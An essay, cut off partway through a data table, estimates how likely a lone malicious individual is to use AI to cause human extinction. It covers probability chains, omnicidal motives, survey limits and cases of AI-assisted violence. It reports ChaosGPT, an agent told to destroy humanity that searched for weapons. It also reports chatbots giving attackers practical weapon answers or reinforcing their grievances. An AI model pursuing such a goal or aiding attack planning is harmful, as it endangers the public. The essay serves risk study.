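# How likely is it that a malicious individual uses AI to cause human extinction?

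## What is being estimated?

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Research on its possible causes covers natural events such as asteroid impacts, the by-products of industry, war, and the misuse of powerful technologies, including by individuals. For most of history, a single person who wanted to kill everyone had no way to do it. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies Joy's warning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He is concerned that an AI system with expert knowledge could lead someone of average ability through work that has so far required years of training.

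The quantity being estimated is the probability that one person, or a very small group with no organisation or state behind it, sets out to kill everyone, uses an AI system as a tool, and succeeds. A probability for cases that fail any of these conditions does not answer the question.

### Where the event begins and ends

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes that discussions of "existential" risk tend to group together: extinction, in which no member of the species survives; an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which people may survive; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future but might even stay prosperous. The distinction affects the size of any estimate. An attack that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count as extinction. People live all over the planet in very different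 circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail everywhere.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts AI catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends to kill. "Omnicide" normally means the deliberate killing of all or almost all humans, but in this paper it also covers unintended deaths. The taxonomy is a tree with five branches, each illustrated by a short fictional scenario.

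| Branch | Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Nobody | A machine economy crowds out farming, and people starve |
| States | Governments | Automated defences escalate a border conflict into global war |
| Institutions | Companies or similar bodies | Robotics companies and governments go to war with each other |
| Individuals | A small group with AI assistants | People who want humanity gone plan a worldwide attack |
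| AI | The AI system itself | AI systems that no longer need people exterminate them |

The five branches cover every case, and they do not overlap as long as each scenario goes under the first branch that fits. For example, if a person tells an autonomous AI system to kill everyone, and the system does all the planning and work, the scenario still goes under individuals because that branch comes before AI in the order.

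The individuals branch differs slightly from the event defined above. It is broader because it includes outcomes with a few survivors, as well as attackers who meant to kill only some people but killed nearly everyone, a case Critch and Tsimerman compare to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. It is also narrower in one respect, because a person who wanted to end humanity and used AI to provoke a war between states would belong in the states branch. The taxonomy doesn't assign probabilities to any branch, so these differences don't affect any estimates yet, but they would if someone used the branch as a forecasting category.

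A similar caution applies to the literature on terrorism. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider the global collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and include harm that terrorists cause unintentionally. They judge the likelihood extremely low in the near to medium term. Deliberate extinction is only part of what they consider, so its likelihood should be even lower.

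### Agents and tools

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, distinguishes agents, which decide for themselves what to do, from tools, the technologies they might use to get what they want. The kind of catastrophe considered here requires both, in what Torres calls an agent-tool coupling. Torres complained that scholars had studied the tools at length but said almost nothing about who would use them.

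The risk depends on both the weapons available and the people who can use them. Torres (2016) illustrates this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with a thought experiment about two worlds. In the first, nearly everyone has access to many different weapons that could each destroy humanity, but the population is full of pacifists. In the second, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but the population is full of psychopaths. The second world seems more dangerous. Likewise, we can learn little about the risk from AI by measuring what a model can do unless we also consider who would use it and for what.

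Torres divides the ways an agent can cause disaster into error (accident) and terror (intent). Accidents may well be the larger danger, since many more people could end the world by mistake than would do it on purpose, but they are a separate problem and have different remedies.

Someone who deliberately causes human extinction must want everyone else dead and place no value on their own survival. Most terrorists don't meet both conditions because they want something from a world that still has people in it, such as territory or political power. Neither does a cult leader who hopes to repopulate the Earth with chosen followers. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that a much broader range of agents might start a global catastrophe than might want to exterminate the species.

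Torres treats narrow AI systems as tools and an AI system with human-level or greater intelligence as an agent in its own right. In the event defined here, the person supplies the goal, no matter how much of the work the AI does.

### From eight billion people to one outcome

The probability breaks down into six terms:

1. The number of people, about eight billion.
2. The share who want it: the fraction of all people who want everyone dead.
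3. The share who try: among those who want it, the fraction who make a serious attempt in a given year.
4. The share who are able with AI: among those who try, the fraction who could, with AI's help, launch an attack that takes hold.
5. The share not stopped: among those who try and are able, the fraction whom no police force, bystander or technical safeguard prevents.
6. The conditional extinction probability: the chance that everyone dies, given that an attack has taken hold.

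Multiplying the six factors gives the expected number of successes per year. When that number is very small, it is practically the same as the annual probability of success.

Each term after the first applies only to the people who remain after the earlier terms. The fourth term, for instance, is the share of able people among those who try, which may differ greatly from the share in the general population. Using the general share instead is an easy mistake, and it can make the product wrong by orders of magnitude. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same construction for AI-assisted attacks in general. It multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per successful attack. It also splits the chance of success into stages, each with a probability that assumes all earlier stages have succeeded.

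If AI triples the probability of one stage and leaves the rest unchanged, the product triples. But a stage with a probability close to zero keeps the product close to zero, however likely the other stages are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that some stages of a biological attack involve physical barriers that AI affects less than it affects information gathering.

AI is unlikely to change only the ability term, so an estimate that adjusts only that term would probably miss part of AI's effect. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI will affect both the attempt rate and the success rate, because its guidance reaches people who previously lacked training and also improves the plans of people who already had the motive. It rates an increase in each as "a realistic possibility" in the near term, and as likely once AI systems can carry out long tasks on their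 own. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, links the two rates in a model of biological attacks by lone actors. When AI makes success much more likely for science graduates, Righetti also doubles their attempt rate, reasoning that more people attempt what they expect to work.

### One year and many years

A risk that looks negligible over one year can look different over a lifetime. If the annual probability is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is that figure multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative probability is what remains:

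1 − (1 − p)^n

An estimate that the risk is 1% is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. A constant annual probability of 0.1% gives a total risk of about 1% over a decade, about 5% over fifty years and about 9.5% over a century. At one in a million per year, the risk over a century is about one in ten thousand.

The formula assumes that p is the same every year, which is a poor assumption when the tools change every few months. A better calculation gives each year its own probability, multiplies together the chances of surviving each year, and subtracts the result from one. This is simple to calculate, but the probability for a year such as 2035 is hard to estimate.

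The same arithmetic applies across people. In the *Bulletin* article, Torres imagines that 500 people in a population of ten billion each have access to a button that would bring total destruction, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. With p at 1% and n at 500, the chance that somebody presses it within the decade is above 99%. Amodei reasons similarly about deliberate attacks. He would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions.

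The formula treats every trial as independent, but when it is applied to extinction, some of the uncertainty is common to all the trials. Perhaps no attack within a lone actor's reach could kill everyone, in which case even a thousand attempts would cause terrible harm but not extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a lone actor could kill everyone should put the cumulative probability of extinction at no more than 10%, however many years or people the calculation covers.

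### Willing and able

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a billion is omnicidal, meaning they want to kill everyone and would act on it given the means. Among eight billion people, the expected number is eight, and the chance that at least one exists is 1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^8,000,000,000, or about 99.97%. Kallenborn and Ackerman don't calculate a probability, but given the size and variety of the human population, they think it "almost certain" that at least a handful of people will decide to exterminate humanity.

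The near-certainty disappears when the count includes only people with the means. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people today could carry out one kind of biological attack. If one person in a billion has the wish, as before, and ability is independent of the wish, the expected number who are both willing and able is 89,000 divided by a billion, or about 0.00009. The chance that even one such person is alive is therefore roughly 1 in 11,000.

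The answer changes with the size of the second group, the people who are able. Righetti puts it at 981,000 if AI systems become good enough at coaching people through both the technical work and the planning, and if nobody adds further safeguards. The expected number of people both willing and able then rises to about 0.001. If AI made everyone able, that number would be eight, about 90,000 times today's figure, even if no more people became willing. The question is therefore how far AI enlarges the capable population, and how much of that growth safeguards can prevent.

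The 89,000 are people who could mount one kind of attack. Righetti does not claim that any of them could cause extinction, and the true number who could may be zero. The 0.00009 figure also assumes that ability and motive are independent. Amodei suspects that they are negatively correlated, since the rare person with the skills probably has a long education, a stable temperament and a career to lose. If he is right, the true figure today is below 0.00009, and AI would raise it faster than the growth in the number of capable people suggests, because the newly capable would include the "disturbed loner" who now lacks the skill or discipline.

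Righetti's inputs imply the opposite correlation. They put the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 0.01 per million in the least trained group, a thirtyfold difference. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is talking about the wish to kill on a vast scale, whereas Righetti's rates are for attempts at one kind of attack, which trained people are presumably more likely to think of and to believe they can manage. Still, whether intent and ability are positively or negatively correlated remains a matter of judgement, and treating them as independent is a simplification made for convenience.

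### What there is to go on

No one has ever caused human extinction, so its probability can't be calculated from how often it has happened. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* describes the same problem for the most severe catastrophes in general, since none has ever happened. The historical record is also biased, because if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be around to count it. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow, and more data would not correct it.

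Evidence exists for parts of the chain. Case histories show who has wanted to kill everyone and how far they got. Base rates, or how often something happens in a comparable population, give a starting point for estimating the share of people who try. Mathematical models describe how risk grows as more people gain access to dangerous means. Experiments compare what people can do with and without AI, and forecasts estimate quantities that nobody has measured.

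Multiplying such pieces together is an established way to estimate the probability of an event without precedent. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It explains that if an unprecedented event would follow from a series of events that do have precedents, its probability is the product of the conditional probabilities along the series. The paper also shows that the method offers little protection against bad inputs. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

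Another weakness of the chain for a malicious individual is that its final step, from an attack that has taken hold to the death of every person, has no precedent. There are precedents only for the wishes, attempts and interrupted plots that come earlier. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, support for one step of a pathway "does not automatically support the entire pathway." For example, an experiment in which AI helped novices with a difficult task would be a reason to raise the fourth term, but not the sixth.

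## Who has wanted to kill everyone, and has any of them turned to AI?

Most terrorists' goals depend on other people surviving. Torres points out that destroying humanity would have defeated the Irish Republican Army's aim of reclaiming Northern Ireland and the Islamic State's aim of Muslim control of the Middle East. The same is true of almost any group with nationalist, separatist, anarchist or Marxist aims.

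Terrorists also usually want an audience, because they hope to frighten or coerce people. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would hear the message if every human were dead, and suggest that the attacker might be addressing God, nature or some future species. Presumably few people would find such an audience enough.

### What could make someone want it

Some people believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this cathartic utopianism, and they find it in extreme interpretations of most major religions, in new religious movements and in groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that every human body will die but trust that something immortal will remain. The dangerous believers are those who think they must bring about the end themselves, since the rest are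 generally content to prepare and wait. In 1997 the members of Heaven's Gate, an American group with beliefs of this kind, killed themselves but nobody else.

Extreme environmentalists can reach a similar position for different reasons. They may draw on Deep Ecology, which rejects the idea that nature exists for humans, and conclude that other species can flourish only if people disappear. Some have less extreme aims. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation, after which people could still have lived as they did in the Stone Age.

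The wish to end suffering has the most explicit argument behind it of any motive for killing everyone. Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and in its strong form no amount of happiness can make up for pain. Dead people don't suffer, and neither do people who are never born, so killing everyone would end human suffering, and the theory seems to make that the right act. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection to the theory in 1958 and called the person who would act on it "the benevolent world-exploder". As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had openly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as its platform.

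Smart's argument also implies that a failed attempt would be very bad, because an attack that killed most people and left the rest injured, bereaved and hungry would add enormously to the suffering it was supposed to end. Torres therefore expects a negative utilitarian to look for a weapon that would probably kill everyone and to avoid one that would leave more people in pain. Someone with Kaczynski's aims would have the opposite preference. So a person's motive affects which attacks they would consider, as well as whether they attack at all.

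An individual may want to kill everyone without following any doctrine. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention people whose severe depression or trauma becomes hatred of the whole species, which they compare to murder-suicide on a vast scale. They also mention people with the delusion that they have been instructed to end the world, and people with private belief systems that are internally consistent but look irrational to others. Torres adds a category of "idiosyncratic agents", such as school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before they die. These attackers have no political goal that depends on survivors, but they wouldn't necessarily kill everyone if they could, because their grievance may be limited to a school or a town.

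Private motives of this sort matter less when an attack takes several people. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, one person would currently find it much harder than a group to cause harm on this scale, and the members of a group usually have to want the same thing. People join violent groups out of family loyalty, for love or for excitement, but hardly anyone would help kill everyone, including their own family, for these reasons. Unlike an individual, who doesn't have to persuade anyone, a group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for everyone's death.

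One way AI could raise the risk, without changing what anybody wants, is by doing the work for which a person now needs colleagues. That person would no longer have to find others who share their motive. Depression, delusion and personal hatred rarely spread through a group, but they would then matter as much as ideology.

### Groups and activists before AI

Kallenborn and Ackerman name several people and groups who wanted all or a large part of humanity dead. Those who went furthest towards acting on that wish expected some people to survive.

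RISE was a radical environmental group in Chicago in the early 1970s. Its members, who saw themselves as enlightened revolutionaries, wanted to kill everyone outside their small group and repopulate the Earth themselves. They did not aim for human extinction, because their plan required them to survive on a habitable planet. Police arrested the group's two young leaders in 1972, before it had harmed anyone.

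Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had far larger ambitions and did far more. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, immersed himself in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that the movement had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes the intended trigger as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Aum turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Aum wanted to end the existing world, but Asahara's role as a new Christ required survivors for him to rule or save.

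The Gaia Liberation Front wanted everyone gone. In its manifesto, the group called humankind an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer", and argued that the planet had to be rid of humans. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the manifesto but describe no attack by the group. They also quote a 1989 item in the *Earth First! Journal*, an environmentalist periodical, whose writer called for research into a way to eliminate humans while sparing every other species. The writer used a scatological mock-Latin name for humans, and it is hard to tell how seriously the item was meant.

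Pentti Linkola, an influential Finnish environmental activist, said he would press a hypothetical button and sacrifice himself without hesitating "if it meant millions of people would die". He thus met one of the two conditions for an omnicidal actor, since he put no value on his own survival, but millions of deaths would leave billions of people alive. Linkola never attempted a mass killing.

None of the four both wanted everyone dead and seriously tried to kill them. RISE and Aum acted, but they wanted some people to survive. Aum is therefore not an example of a group that tried to cause extinction, because its leader did not want it. The Gaia Liberation Front did want everyone dead but, as far as Kallenborn and Ackerman report, only wrote about it. Four cases are too few to support a general rule.

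### Palm Springs

The closest match so far to someone who wanted to kill everyone and turned to AI is Guy Edward Bartkus, who used an AI chat program. On 17 May 2025, Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him, injured four other people and wrecked the clinic. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that no embryos were damaged.

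Bartkus was a follower of efilism, which takes its name from "life" spelled backwards. According to the Long Beach Post, a New Jersey man named Gary Mosher invented efilism and has promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. It grew out of antinatalism, the belief that having children is wrong because life involves suffering and nobody can consent to being born. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, explains that efilists go further and regard the extermination of all conscious organisms as morally desirable. In an audio recording, Bartkus said he ultimately hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life".

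This is very close to the position that, two years earlier, Kallenborn and Ackerman had found no violent actor openly defending. Futurism traces pro-mortalism, a related belief that it is better not to exist, to negative utilitarianism. Bartkus used "pro-mortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably, although Pozzoli describes pro-mortalists as opposed to harming others. The FBI called the bombing terrorism driven by "antinatalist beliefs", and Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* notes that the word had apparently never appeared in an official FBI crime report before.

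Doctrine was probably not Bartkus's only motive. Read's *The age of radical message-board utilitarian terrorism* describes a message that Bartkus posted on a pro-suicide forum a few days before the attack, saying he was about to kill himself. The FBI also pointed to "nihilistic ideations" and a friend's recent suicide. It is hard to know whether the philosophy made him want to die or gave him a reason to kill others too. An estimate of the risk therefore can't simply add people with ideological motives to people with personal ones, because the same person may have both.

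Bartkus wanted all life to end, but the bombing was not an attempt to end it. He chose the clinic as a symbol of procreation and said he was acting "to get people's attention". He built a website with a question-and-answer page and tried to livestream the explosion. Pozzoli argues that he wanted to bring a little-known ideology into the mainstream and to win recognition as a terrorist. Because both aims required people to survive, Bartkus should be counted among those who wish for everyone's death but not among those who have seriously attempted omnicide.

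### What the AI program contributed

The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. He did so on 22 January 2025, three days before an alleged accomplice came to stay with him and nearly four months before the bombing. Officials did not name the program, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). That report says both men used AI, but the Department of Justice's account mentions only Bartkus's use. Neither source includes the program's answers.

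Bartkus had other sources of help. Investigators believe he ran a YouTube channel whose archived videos go back at least six years, and Good Morning America reports that several appear to show tests of homemade explosive devices. The earliest videos would predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Prosecutors say the alleged accomplice supplied large quantities of material and spent two weeks at the house, where the two men ran "experiments" in a garage. These are allegations from a criminal complaint and have not been proven in court.

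The records show that Bartkus, who held an omnicidal philosophy, asked an AI system for help with a weapon, but not how much difference it made. Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning the increase in someone's chance of success over what they would have had with their existing tools. Measuring it would require knowing what Bartkus would have built without the AI system. He might have built the same bomb, a worse one or none at all, though his years of practice make it least likely that he would have built none.

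The case also makes it less reassuring that collaborators would need to share an ideology, a point from which Kallenborn and Ackerman take comfort. Efilism has few followers, but Bartkus found a collaborator with similar views in another state. The two men met in fringe online forums through their opposition to procreation, Ding and colleagues report. Such forums can connect people whose beliefs are so rare that they would be unlikely to meet by chance.

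### An instruction to destroy humanity

A person can also give AI the whole task. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up a program called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It was a version of Auto-GPT, open-source software that repeatedly prompted an OpenAI language model to plan a step, carry it out with tools such as web search, and choose the next step. The program looked up powerful weapons, tried and failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but it did no known damage.

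The user published videos of ChaosGPT at work, which suggests a stunt or a provocative demonstration more than a sincere attempt. Even so, it is a clear example of someone giving an AI system the goal of killing everyone.

Gary Ackerman discussed this kind of misuse a few months later with Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*. He thought that terrorists might one day create a malevolent AI and instruct it to destroy humanity, but called the idea "highly speculative" because no existing system could do this. He said nobody knew whether one would be able to in five years, in fifty years or ever. ChaosGPT's failure supports his judgement about the systems of 2023. It is poor evidence about later ones, because the program failed for lack of ability and someone could give the same instruction to a more capable model.

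### Attackers with narrower aims

Many more attackers have consulted AI about ordinary violence. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reviews a cluster of cases from 2025 and 2026. The table covers four of them, along with the Florida State University shooting described in *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* (Thubron, 2026).

| Attack | Reported use of AI | Outcome | Basis for the claim about AI |
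|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about explosives, buying fireworks and getting a phone anonymously | A soldier set off a vehicle bomb and died, probably by suicide | Police |
| Florida State University, 2025 | Constant contact with ChatGPT, possibly including advice on the crime | Two people died and six were injured | A victim's lawyer |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Help with planning over six months | A 16-year-old stabbed three classmates | Varga's review |
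| Tira, Israel, 2025 | Questions about attack methods | A 16-year-old attempted a knife attack on police | Varga's review |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Conversations about firearms, explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings | Eight people died, as did the shooter | Chat records that a reporter reviewed |

None of these attackers is known to have wanted to kill everyone, but their cases show that people planning violence do turn to AI. We also have slightly better evidence about what they got from it than we do in the Palm Springs case.

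After the Las Vegas bombing, the local sheriff called the attacker's use of ChatGPT a "game changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). They could both be right, because a chatbot can save someone a lot of searching even if every fact it gives is already public. But the attacker was a Special Forces soldier, and the questions that police listed included practical matters such as where to shop. His use of ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can give an untrained person an ability they lack.

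The Tumbler Ridge evidence is more direct. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on the teenage shooter's chat history and several other sources. Between June 2025 and the attack, the shooter repeatedly asked ChatGPT about building and using firearms, and it gave practical answers. It also estimated the casualties of an imagined shooting. OpenAI had closed one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025 without alerting the police, and found a second only after the attack. We can't tell from these sources whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT's help.

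Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting. The investigation does not establish that OpenAI did anything wrong, and the claim about advice comes from a lawyer who said the suspect "may have" asked for it.

The largest tally comes from the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in July 2024. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, the inquiry received a list of more than 30 cases in which AI had assisted attackers, involving eleven AI models and more than 70 deaths. One was a November 2025 attack in Delhi linked to al-Qaeda, for which an engineer in the group is said to have researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. The summary is not a strong source, and it puts the Tumbler Ridge shooting in the wrong month. If its totals are roughly right, the cases averaged two to three deaths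 each. Killings on that scale are evidence about AI-assisted murder, but we can't extrapolate from them to estimate the chance of extinction.

### Could a chatbot supply the wish?

So far the attackers have had their own motives, and the AI has helped, or failed to help, with the means. Varga argues that a grievance can also grow through conversations with a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because of how developers train them, whereas friends and relatives often object. Most people with radical opinions never act on them, and Varga thinks these everyday objections are part of the reason. Someone who spends months talking to a chatbot that agrees with them would hear fewer objections. They might also come to see the resulting beliefs as entirely their own, which would make those beliefs harder to change.

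If Varga is right, AI could also increase the share of people who want to kill, but the evidence is thin. Varga acknowledges that some of the proposed mechanisms extend older ideas about radicalisation to a new setting, and that the cases don't prove a single causal pathway. Varga also has a commercial interest in the problem, having founded a company that has developed software for monitoring conversations between people and AI systems.

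The best-documented case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021, aged 19, tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after exchanging thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he called Sarai. He saw himself as a Sith assassin from *Star Wars* and expected to be reunited with Sarai after death. He also had mental health problems and claimed to be avenging a 1919 massacre. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, considered this the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise themselves towards political violence, although a French court was then hearing a case that might be similar.

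Later claims come mainly from lawsuits. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT kept a detailed profile of the Tumbler Ridge shooter and expressed empathy with her grievances in ways that imitated a human relationship. The New Republic reports that Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in 2025 after attempting a mass-casualty attack on Miami International Airport. His family claims in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini chatbot directed him to do it. If a court accepted that claim, the case would fall outside the event considered here, and it would mean that the tool and the agent are not always as separate as Torres assumes.

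Extremists could build chatbots to recruit people. Jonathan Hall, who reviews the United Kingdom's terrorism laws, tested this possibility on Character.ai, an app for creating AI personas, where a persona of an Islamic State commander sent him recruitment messages. Allen thinks that persona was more likely made as a joke or satire, and regards purpose-built terrorist chatbots as possible but not yet a real threat. A user would still have to seek out the persona and keep talking to it. The examples Allen discusses are jihadist and far-right, so even a successful recruitment chatbot would mostly produce people whose goals require some of humanity to survive.

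### Why the cases give no rate

Ackerman told Stone that "there are definitely people who would like to destroy humanity", and the Palm Springs case supports his claim. Their number is much harder to estimate, because cases become known only through an arrest, an attack or a published manifesto, and people who want the same thing but stay silent are not counted.

Some people who wanted to kill everyone may be recorded only as another kind of attacker, such as a school shooter. Bartkus's recommended works included transcripts of videos that he attributed to the gunman who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. The speaker in the videos supports the efilists because he hates "life and value". The attribution is uncertain, and Pozzoli notes that the gunman tried to destroy evidence before his attack and did not seem interested in promoting an ideology. If the videos are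 his, he had some sympathy for ending all life, which his choice of target did not reveal.

Published statements can also lead us to overestimate the number of omnicidal actors, who by definition would act if they had the means. Linkola spoke of mass death but did not act on it, and most efilists have never attacked anyone. The number of members in an online forum is therefore a poor estimate of the number of omnicidal actors.

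AI companies' records also cover people who have not yet attacked. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 for credible and imminent attack planning, Head Topics reports from the inquiry. That figure doesn't separate a plan to kill one person from a wish to kill everyone, and it depends on OpenAI's threshold for referral, how many people use its products and what its systems detect. Brian Fishman, who heads policy on strategic risks at OpenAI, told the inquiry that he wasn't surprised by the number of cases involving ChatGPT, given how widely people use it. As more of the population uses chatbots, more attackers will have used one, even if AI has no effect on violence.

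A list of known cases can only give a minimum for how many people sincerely want everyone dead. If a search found eight such people alive today, they would make up at least one in a billion of the world's population. But the true share could still be one in a million, or 8,000 people, if nearly all of them had never told anyone.

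## How often does extreme malice lead to an attempt?

Known cases give a minimum for how many people want everyone dead, but estimating the risk requires a rate. Many people will agree with a destructive statement in a survey. Fewer hold the wish, since respondents often agree with things they don't mean. Fewer still make a serious attempt, and most of those who start give up before they could succeed. Righetti similarly distinguishes between people who would tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to start one, and people who would actually work to cause one. Survey figures for destructive attitudes can exceed 10%, while estimated attempt rates are nearer one in a hundred million per year, so using one in place of the other would produce an error of a factor of millions.

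### Surveys of destructive wishes

*The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) measures a desire to tear down the established order so that something new can begin, which sounds close to a wish for general destruction. The paper uses eight surveys conducted in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in all. In one survey, 1,004 adults rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale, including "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things" and, about political and social institutions, "just let them all burn". The average score was 0.17 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Most people rejected most of the statements, but a minority agreed with many of them.

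The size of that minority depends on the cutoff. According to the abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, chaotic motives have "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. *Burn it All Down*, an Outside the Beltway blog post about the published research, puts only 5% in the group that purely wants to burn everything down. The early version drew on 5,157 people in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes one of its questions, about needing chaos because life is otherwise too boring, which someone could agree with without wanting anyone to die.

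Even the 5% figure is weak evidence of how many people wish for extinction. Petersen and colleagues propose that the need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel that society has pushed them aside. These people hope to gain status once the old order has fallen, which requires other people to survive. The behaviour they studied was also very mild by comparison. High scorers were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians of both parties, partly to mobilise others against them and partly to amuse their friends.

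Research on cruelty has a similar limitation. According to *What is malevolence?*, over 16% of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. But "some people" could mean an ex-husband or a rival gang. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. Some respondents said that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave all three of these answers, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These numbers are disturbing, but they don't measure a desire for extinction, because punishing people forever requires keeping them alive.

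Surveys that mention extinction more directly also have problems. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* covers 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. They generally thought human extinction needed to be prevented, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. These results describe typical opinion, and a few people with the opposite view would barely affect them. Quartz's *Half of young Americans would rather a giant meteor destroy the Earth* reports a poll from the 2016 presidential campaign in which 55% of young Americans preferred a meteor destroying the Earth to a Trump presidency, and 34% preferred it to a Clinton presidency. Presumably almost all of them were expressing their opinion of the candidates.

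The social psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that some people who talk about the end of the world mean human extinction, while others mean a transformation of civilisation that might lead to utopia. Someone who answers yes to "Should the world end?" could therefore expect to live in a better world afterwards.

### Why a survey can't find one person in a million

Suppose that one person in a million sincerely wants everyone dead, and that 1% of survey respondents say they do because they are joking, bored or clicking at random. A survey of a million people would then find about 10,000 false positives and one true positive. The result would be about 1%, and it would be almost exactly the same if the true share were one in a billion.

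Researchers can remove some of the bad answers. Petersen and colleagues added two statements with the opposite meaning, so that people who agree with everything would contradict themselves, and the spread of scores hardly changed. Requiring several matching answers, as in the survey on eternal punishment, is stricter. If 1% of people falsely answered yes to each of three questions, and the errors were independent, only one person in a million would pass all three by mistake. In the example, false positives would still be as common as true ones. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who answers one question as a joke can do the same with the other two.

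Sample size would be a problem even if everyone answered honestly. When a survey of n people finds nobody with a trait, the 95% upper limit on the trait's frequency is about 3/n. If all 10,921 participants in the chaos studies had sincerely said that they did not want humanity to end, the share of people who do want it to end could still be as high as one in 3,600, or about 2.2 million people worldwide.

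Online polls on the subject provide mostly guesses rather than data. In *thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*, a forum discussion, one commenter guesses that if 100,000 people each had a button that would end humanity, there would be a 1% chance per day that somebody pressed it. That is one in ten million per person per day, although the commenter writes one in a hundred million, and about 37 presses per million people over a year. Nobody can check the guess, and pressing a button, unlike a real attempt, takes no planning, money or patience.

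### Counting attempts

Counting what people have done avoids the problem of insincere answers. The usual measure is the attempt rate, the number of serious attempts per million person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. Righetti estimates this rate for attempts to cause a deadly epidemic, and counts an attempt as serious if it involves at least a month of sustained effort. Since no terrorist has succeeded in causing such an epidemic, he looks at rates for events that seem comparable.

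| Comparison | Basis | Events per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates who sought biological weapons | About half of 13 cases, 1993–2024 | 0.01 |
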